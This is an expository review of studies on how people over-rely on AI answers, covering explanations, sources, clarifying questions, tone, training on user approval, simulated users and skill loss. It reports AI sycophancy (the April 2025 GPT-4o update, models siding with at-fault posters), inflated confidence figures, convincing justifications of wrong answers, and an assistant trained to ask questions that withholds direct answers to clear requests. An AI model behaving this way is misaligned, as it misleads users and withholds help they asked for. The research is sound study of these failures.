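Whether such adjustments are honest depends partly on whether the model uses words or numbers. "Probably" has no exact meaning, so a model communicates accurately when it describes an 80% chance with a phrase that readers will take to mean 80%, even if the best phrase differs between languages. But stating "90%" for answers that are right 80% of the time is false, and it misleads anyone who records the model's results, compares it with another model or uses its numbers in further calculations. The benefit may not last, because users who find out that "90%" means 80% will discount the next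 figure even more. Terranova and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Yona and colleagues that people can trust a model with imperfect knowledge as long as it communicates its uncertainty honestly.

The case for false numbers is therefore weak, especially since a developer can try honest ways of correcting the same mistake. The model could display 80% with a note that this is high enough to accept the answer, given the consequences of an error. It could also show how often its earlier answers rated 80% were right. Either approach might fail, so the developer would have to compare the decisions people make with each version, including how many wrong answers they accept.

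## Explanations, sources, questions and tone

Besides stating their confidence, language models usually give reasons for their answers, and they may add links, ask the user a question first or write in a friendly tone. Developers can change all of these through training, instructions to the model or interface design. Researchers need to measure separately how each feature affects people's acceptance of right and wrong answers, because a feature that makes people accept more of both may only have made the model more persuasive.

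### Explanations of the answer

An explanation could in principle expose an error, since a bad reason should make the user suspicious. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments on whether explanations improve decisions. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people without AI, by 0.59 standard deviations on average, but the predictions alone could account for that. In the 11 comparisons that isolated the effect of the explanation, it added only 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The effect varied between experiments, and the researchers estimated that in a new setting it could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

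An average near zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer LSAT questions. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Some people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted supporting words in a review or gave a short written argument for an LSAT answer. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data from this study.

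On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting for that answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when it was wrong.

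Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Explanations may have had little to add to the confidence score. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 answers it was less confident about, so people already had a good idea where to look. To find the eighth error, they would have had to doubt the other 25 answers, 24 of which were right. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did not work significantly better than automatic ones, so poor explanation quality doesn't seem to account for the result.

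Fluent explanations written by language models may have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a table of facts about a person. Half predicted whether the person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, and the others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

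Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it stood alone. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive style seemed to have a smaller one. In an unplanned analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more. Since the neutral style had the clearest effect, a developer probably can't keep people from accepting more wrong predictions by telling the model to write plainly.

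The model wrote its explanations from facts that participants could already see, and those facts only loosely predict a student's result. A sensible paragraph about study time and health can accompany a wrong prediction as easily as a right one, so readers can't use it to catch the error.

Bansal and Marusich varied the explanation within an experiment, which is better evidence of what the explanation itself does than a comparison of different experiments. The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues may seem to conflict with these results because it associated explanations with larger gains over people working alone, but that association comes from comparing different experiments.

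### Sources and contradictions

Links let people check an answer against something other than the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, the participants' final answer agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases. The participants then tried each question again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

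Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. A participant accepted ChatGPT's answer at first, then found from the sources that it was based on the wrong board size.

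Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional model called Theta helped them and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet themselves. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy on right and wrong answers from Theta:

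| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources without an explanation led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen hard questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Wrong answers to such questions tend to seem more plausible.

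The best format depends on how accurate the model is. In this experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a model that is right with probability *p*, the explanation would improve their overall accuracy when:

6.5p > 8.7(1 − p), or p > 0.57

With a model that is right 95% of the time, people would score about 77% with both explanations and sources, and 71% with sources alone. A developer of an accurate model would therefore have a reason to include explanations, even though they make people accept more of its errors. The choice would be different if accepting an error did far more harm than rejecting a right answer. People may also respond differently to a model they know is accurate.

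Sources had a limited effect partly because most people did not open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19.5% of cases without sources, 24.2% with sources they did not open and 37.0% with sources they did open. People who open links may be more careful in other ways too, so this comparison may overstate the benefit of opening them. Even when people opened the sources, they accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the links were real and mostly accurate. They also spent about twice as long on each question. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

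Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Because the researchers had not planted the contradictions and only three questions had them, other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

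Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. Developers could also train models to contradict themselves less, but they would need to check that this removes the errors too. Otherwise, users would lose one of the few clues they have to those errors.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, while the explanations in the studies by Bansal, Marusich and Kim mostly did not help people reject wrong answers. The cost-benefit account suggests that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check, which could reconcile these results.

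An explanation can affect overreliance in opposite directions. It may convince people who don't check the answer, but it may also lead more people to check, or help them find the error when they do:

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − c) × a + c × (1 − d)

Here *c* is the share of answers that people check, *a* is the share of wrong answers they accept when they don't check, and *d* is the probability that a check reveals the error. Suppose that without an explanation people check 20% of answers, find half of the errors when they check, and accept 80% of wrong answers when they don't. They then accept 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of wrong answers. If a fluent explanation raises *a* to 90% and changes nothing else, the total rises to 82%. If an equally convincing explanation is so easy to check that people check half of the answers and find 80% of the errors in those, the total falls to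 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%.

The principle fits most of the results. Tracing a highlighted path is much quicker than solving a large maze. Judging a beer review takes only about 17 seconds, so highlighting can't save much time. Following an argument about an LSAT question may take as much thought as answering the question. Theta's explanations contained facts that participants could not verify without opening a link. Participants could spot a contradiction without outside information, however, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation contained one.

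However, it is not enough for an explanation to be easy to check. The contradiction about Brazil takes one division to find, yet people accepted nearly 70% of wrong answers with contradictions of this kind. Many may have read the explanation without testing it, or failed to see that there was anything to test. Explanations of right answers also have to look different from explanations of wrong ones. To prepare Theta's responses, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, then why the wrong one was correct, and it gave reasons for both. When participants saw an explanation without sources, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 on a seven-point scale if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

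A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward convincing reasons for right and wrong answers almost equally. The developer could instead show people explanations for a mix of right and wrong answers, and reward the model according to how well those people tell the two apart. Explanations that made people suspicious of every answer would then count as failures.

People may also misunderstand what an explanation is. Nine of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities that people confuse when they believe this. A *plausible* explanation seems coherent to people, a *faithful* one reflects the model's actual computation, and a *useful* one helps people achieve their goal. Someone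 who only wants to check an answer may not need a faithful explanation, because how a model found a proof doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. But someone who wants to know whether a model rejected a job applicant because of age needs a faithful explanation, since a plausible one could hide the real reason.

### Making people think before they accept

Users given an explanation can still accept an answer without checking it, so cognitive forcing makes them stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that forcing steps reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy demanding thinking, also benefited more. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy such thinking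 less are more likely to follow a chatbot, so forcing may help least where overreliance is greatest.

Ghosh and colleagues compared forcing steps for AI-assisted writing, where a user has to judge a whole draft instead of a single answer. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing essential step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final judgment, people in one group had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked to continue.

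People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. On drafts without errors, the assumptions group wrongly rejected the fewest and the control group the most, though these differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking a question beats asking none.

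Even the ranking of the questions is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, yet 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the less patient people dropped out, those who remained would have looked more careful even if the exercise had no effect. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of an accurate judgment, the opposite of the unadjusted result. It also indicates that people were more accurate on drafts with errors, whereas the unadjusted results show that they were less accurate. One possible explanation for both reversals is that the analysis modelled inaccurate judgments instead of accurate ones.

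If the advantage of the assumptions exercise is real, it may come from directing people's attention to the errors, which were planted in the plan. Asking what a step assumes is a fairly direct way to test whether the step suits the task. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. The exercise led them to notice that the AI had assumed access to information the task did not provide. To answer a "what if" question, people have to imagine changing a step that may have nothing wrong with it. One participant called this "more mental work than I expected", and another felt that it interrupted their thinking.

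Participants in the main experiment rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one, although the combination did not lead to the fewest accepted errors. They also found the combination more mentally demanding than the assumptions exercise alone. As with explanations, a company that chose a design by asking users what helped them could pick one that takes more effort without helping them catch more errors.

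### Clarifying questions

A model may also ask clarifying questions, which should make its answers more suitable, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people then read the answers less carefully. In the experiment, 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, from a brief that listed several requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and adapted its answer to their replies. One of the assistant's three answers met every requirement, and each of the other two broke one. For example, it might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the brief required installation within one week.

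| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer unchanged when it met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted the answer unchanged when it broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

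Part of the rise in accepted good answers is a real benefit. Without questions, the system picked between possible preferences at random, so its answers suited people less well. With questions, the share of answers that people wanted to change because of their own preferences fell from 19% to 11%. But people also accepted more faulty answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and faulty answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were more accepting but not much better at telling good answers from faulty ones.

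The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who received questions, 60% accepted an answer with an error on one of those topics, compared with 43% when the error was on another topic. They also identified the error less often when asking for changes (23% compared with 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic may seem settled once the user has discussed it, or that a paragraph that matches the user's choice may seem right in other respects too. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant always used the replies. Testing an assistant that was given people's preferences in advance, and so could match them without asking, would help to show which is correct.

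Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust survey would have missed the change in behaviour. Participants' descriptions of their own habits were not much help either, since 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

After the last decision, the researchers explained the errors and asked people whether they had noticed them. People who said they had noticed an error had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). These reports come from memory and may be inaccurate, but they suggest that vague doubt rarely changes what people do. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may therefore do little unless it also helps people find the specific mistake.

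Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant should apply extra checks to the parts of its answer that depend on the user's replies, since users examine those parts less. This would keep the benefits of the assistant's questions. It would work best for errors such as a missed deadline, which a program can find by comparing the answer with the user's request. Factual errors may be harder for both programs and people to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error, so the main experiment left factual errors out.

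### Warmth and conversational manner

A friendly tone can also make people agree with a chatbot more often. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. Some people had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Everyone could also use search engines and other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

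People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The estimated odds of agreement were about twice as high, so if people accepted 50% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers, they would accept about 67% of the warm one's. For right answers, the odds rose by almost the same factor (1.9, compared with 2.1), but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, and these results don't show that it affects only wrong answers.

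The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on people's accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The warm and neutral chatbots also differed only modestly in tone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the warm one's warmth at 5.7 and the neutral one's at 4.8, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly friendly.

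Tone did not significantly affect whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to depend mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary websites were not. The choice of questions may explain this, because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, and someone who looked for confirmation on the web could easily have found it.

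The warm chatbot in this experiment rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers without changing their content. Training a model to be warm could also change the content, for instance by making the model less likely to contradict a user, which would be a form of sycophancy. People would then see more wrong answers, and the warm tone would lead them to accept a larger share of those answers. A developer can check for this by asking the model the same factual questions before and after the training, including some in which the user states a false belief.

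A conversational manner can also make false information more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar with 477 people, who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each person submitted one question and received incorrect information in a style that was either more or less conversational. People found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The experiment measured trust instead of reliance, and it would need a comparison with correct answers to show whether the style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

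Liao and Sundar also varied how the assistant prompted people to check its answer. Some people saw a small warning icon, some saw a button they could click to check the information, and some had to click such a button to continue. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which nearly half did when it was optional. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, which may explain part of the difference. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with more trust in chatbots were less likely to open other sources, which suggests that an optional button will tend to go unused by the people who need it most. A required check would reach them too, but it is a form of cognitive forcing and may cause the same frustration.

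## Choosing what to learn from users

In most experiments on explanations, sources and tone, the researchers know the right answers, so they can count the errors that people accept. Developers training a conversational assistant rarely know the right answers, since many requests have no single one, but they still need to score every reply. They can base the score on what users approve of at the time, on conversations with simulated users, or on what happens to people later. This choice matters because the assistant learns to do whatever raises its score, even if that makes people's decisions worse.

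### Immediate approval

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly fine-tune it on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which one they will choose. It gives each reply a score, and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

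The assistant then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now use other signals too, such as synthetic data based on written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and one reply corrects it while another agrees with it. Three of ten raters know the facts and choose the correction. The other seven choose the agreeable reply because it sounds more pleasant. The preference model then scores the agreeable reply about 0.85 higher, and the assistant learns to agree, although none of the raters wanted a wrong answer. An assistant can learn to sound confident in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which raters often preferred confident replies whether or not they were right,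 and reward models favoured certainty over accuracy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

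Giving user ratings more weight can make training favour a flattering reply over an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, and they did not catch the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. It had therefore used approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the release decision was unlikely to reveal a fault caused by training on approval. OpenAI calls its explanation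 an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

### How agreeable advice affects people

Sycophancy about facts is fairly easy to detect, because someone can check the facts. It is harder to detect in personal advice, where a model may endorse something the user did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

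For general requests for advice, these rates include only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, a median of 885 out of 3,027 per model. The researchers tested the models in 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read one reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from those who received critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7:

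| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship meant agreeing that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves. A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on either judgment. People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to solve the problem.

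Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and one of the other experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from flattery, because they had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Harsh criticism may have lowered people's confidence as much as flattery raised it. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

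It is also unclear which group in the live chat judged their conflicts more accurately, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined conflicts give better evidence of distorted judgment, since the forum's users had already agreed that the person was at fault. The paper's title mentions dependence, but the experiments measured people's intention to return after a single session, which is weaker evidence of dependence than a record of what they did over the following months.

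### Training with simulated users

Ratings of single replies also undervalue actions that only help later in a conversation. A clarifying question may look less useful than a full draft, even if it leads to a better draft two messages later. To reward such questions, a developer needs to know how the conversation would continue, but collecting many continuations from real people for every possible reply would cost too much. Many researchers therefore use a user simulator, a model that plays the user's part.

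Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant in this way. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's score depends on how the whole conversation turns out:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

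In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides a program but makes wrong assumptions, such as that common words should be removed. Another reply asks which method the user wants. If the score counts only immediate task success, both replies get zero, because the first program is wrong and the second reply contains no program. If the score includes the next two or three turns, the question scores much higher because it leads to a correct program.

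Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and had GPT-4o mini play the user. With simulated users, the trained assistant solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems, compared with 12.5% for an assistant that was only instructed to ask questions. On programming tasks, the figures were 13.0% and 11.0%. In a separate test, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also failed to answer directly on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%.

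The researchers then had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. These gains are useful if the documents were as good as their writers thought, but the participants rated their own work. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described in the previous section, an assistant's clarifying questions also led people to spend less time reviewing its answers and to accept more faulty ones. Some of the time saved with CollabLLM could likewise be time people should have spent checking.

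### Simulated users who behave too well

A simulated user helps training only if what the assistant learns also works with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same.

The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to act like a human user and given a goal, such as shortening a text. A second version began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third was given a persona, such as an impatient person who expects quick answers. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the same underlying model on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

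Each simulated conversation lasted up to five turns. Two other language models then scored it from 0 to 10, and training made replies from high-scoring conversations more likely. The scoring models were given the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages.

The researchers first compared the assistants on 1,024 real conversations that they had kept out of training. For each one, the assistant wrote the next reply, and other AI models marked it against a checklist:

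| Simulated user in training | Wins against the starting assistant | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with a persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

When the simulated user relied on role-play, using a stronger model did not significantly improve the assistant. With fine-tuned simulators, the assistant beat the starting version in 68.4% of comparisons when the simulator had 14 billion parameters and in 75.0% when it had 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more accurately how real users write.

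They then tested three of the assistants with 283 people, who wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, participants chose between replies from two anonymous assistants, shown side by side, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no clear preference for it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing model.

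A developer who tested only with the role-playing model would have missed this difference. In conversations with that model, training with it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 without ever having trained with the role-playing model. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, however, the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9, and the one trained with the simulator scored 82.5. Developers therefore need to test an assistant with users unlike those in its training, preferably real people. *CollabBench* (2026) reports large gains for assistants in cooperative games, but it both trains and scores them with simulated players.

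The role-playing models were poor substitutes for real users because they tended to write clear, cooperative and predictable messages. Real users leave out information, rephrase things confusingly and become frustrated. An assistant that has practised only with cooperative users has not learned how to respond to this, and a weak reply can make the next message harder to handle. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between assistants grew with each turn. The fine-tuned simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, but made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on working out what the user wants.

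Simulated users can also mislead developers about which design changes matter. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 fully simulated conversations with conversations between an AI and 290 real people. The AI either negotiated over a job or had a reason to hide information. In the simulations, the user's personality and the AI's characteristics influenced the results to a similar degree. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it showed some of its reasoning. Part of this difference may come from the mix of personalities. The researchers made half of the simulated users disagreeable, but only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, which made an effect of that trait hard to detect.

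### Why a realistic simulator is not enough

The study by Suh and colleagues measured which reply people preferred, and people can prefer a reply that misleads them. Participants described the best assistant's writing as more personal and better organised. Those are sensible reasons to choose a blog post draft, but someone choosing between two medical answers might give the same reasons and pick the wrong one. To measure reliance, the researchers would have had to put errors in some replies and count how many of those errors participants kept.

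A more realistic simulator could make overreliance worse if the developer uses the wrong reward. Suppose a simulated user accepts confident errors as often as real people do. An assistant rewarded for that user's satisfaction can learn to make confident errors, while one rewarded for the accuracy of the user's final decision can learn to make its errors easier to notice.

Messages alone may not be enough to build such a simulator. Biswas and Lin studied scrutiny in chat records and found that a user's next message rarely shows whether they checked an answer elsewhere or acted on it. A simulator for training appropriate reliance would also need data from experiments that recorded people's decisions when the model was right and when it was wrong.

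### What happens after the conversation

Some effects of an assistant appear only when people have to work without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a tool for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. About half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the main concepts.

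Access to the assistant lowered quiz scores by 17%, which Shen and Tamkin describe as two grade points (p = 0.010). It did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent much of the session writing questions to it. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
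|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over all the coding | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Handed over more and more as they went | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the people who learned most used the assistant to build understanding as well as to produce code. The table cannot show that their method caused the higher scores. The groups were small. The largest had seven people, who asked only about concepts, and the smallest had two, who had the assistant write code and then asked questions about it. Those who asked good questions may also have been more interested in learning. The comparison between people with and without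 the assistant is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned access at random. But the quiz came immediately after the tasks, and the researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to have the assistant write the code.

People who rely on a model still need the skills to catch its errors. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that beginners may never acquire them.

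Research on tutoring suggests that a different design can prevent much of this loss. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI. Those with a tutoring version, which used hints from teachers and avoided giving away the answer, scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the tutoring group did about as well as them. The tutoring group's large gains in practice did not improve what they could do alone, so a developer who trained a tutor to maximise practice scores would be optimising a poor measure of learning.

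Later outcomes are also difficult to use as a training signal. They arrive slowly, and a single conversation usually has a small effect on them. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed to detect an effect with 80% probability:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The effect (*d*) in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was 0.738 standard deviations, which takes about 29 people per group to detect. An effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600. A large developer could run such a test to compare two versions of an assistant, but not for every reply. A practical approach would be to find features of conversations, such as questions about how the code works, that predict later outcomes, and reward those features. The developer would then have to keep checking that the features still predict the outcomes, because the assistant may learn to produce them without benefiting the user.

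### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for a broader kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not necessarily count, because someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars may still understand their situation and act on their values.

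An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user, without showing the conversations to the researchers. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports rates of about one in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Even at these low rates, 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 of the first kind and 17,000 of the second. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send with little or no change.

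Most of these cases show only a risk, because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next. But some users returned and expressed regret about messages the assistant had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Anthropic says the assistant's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

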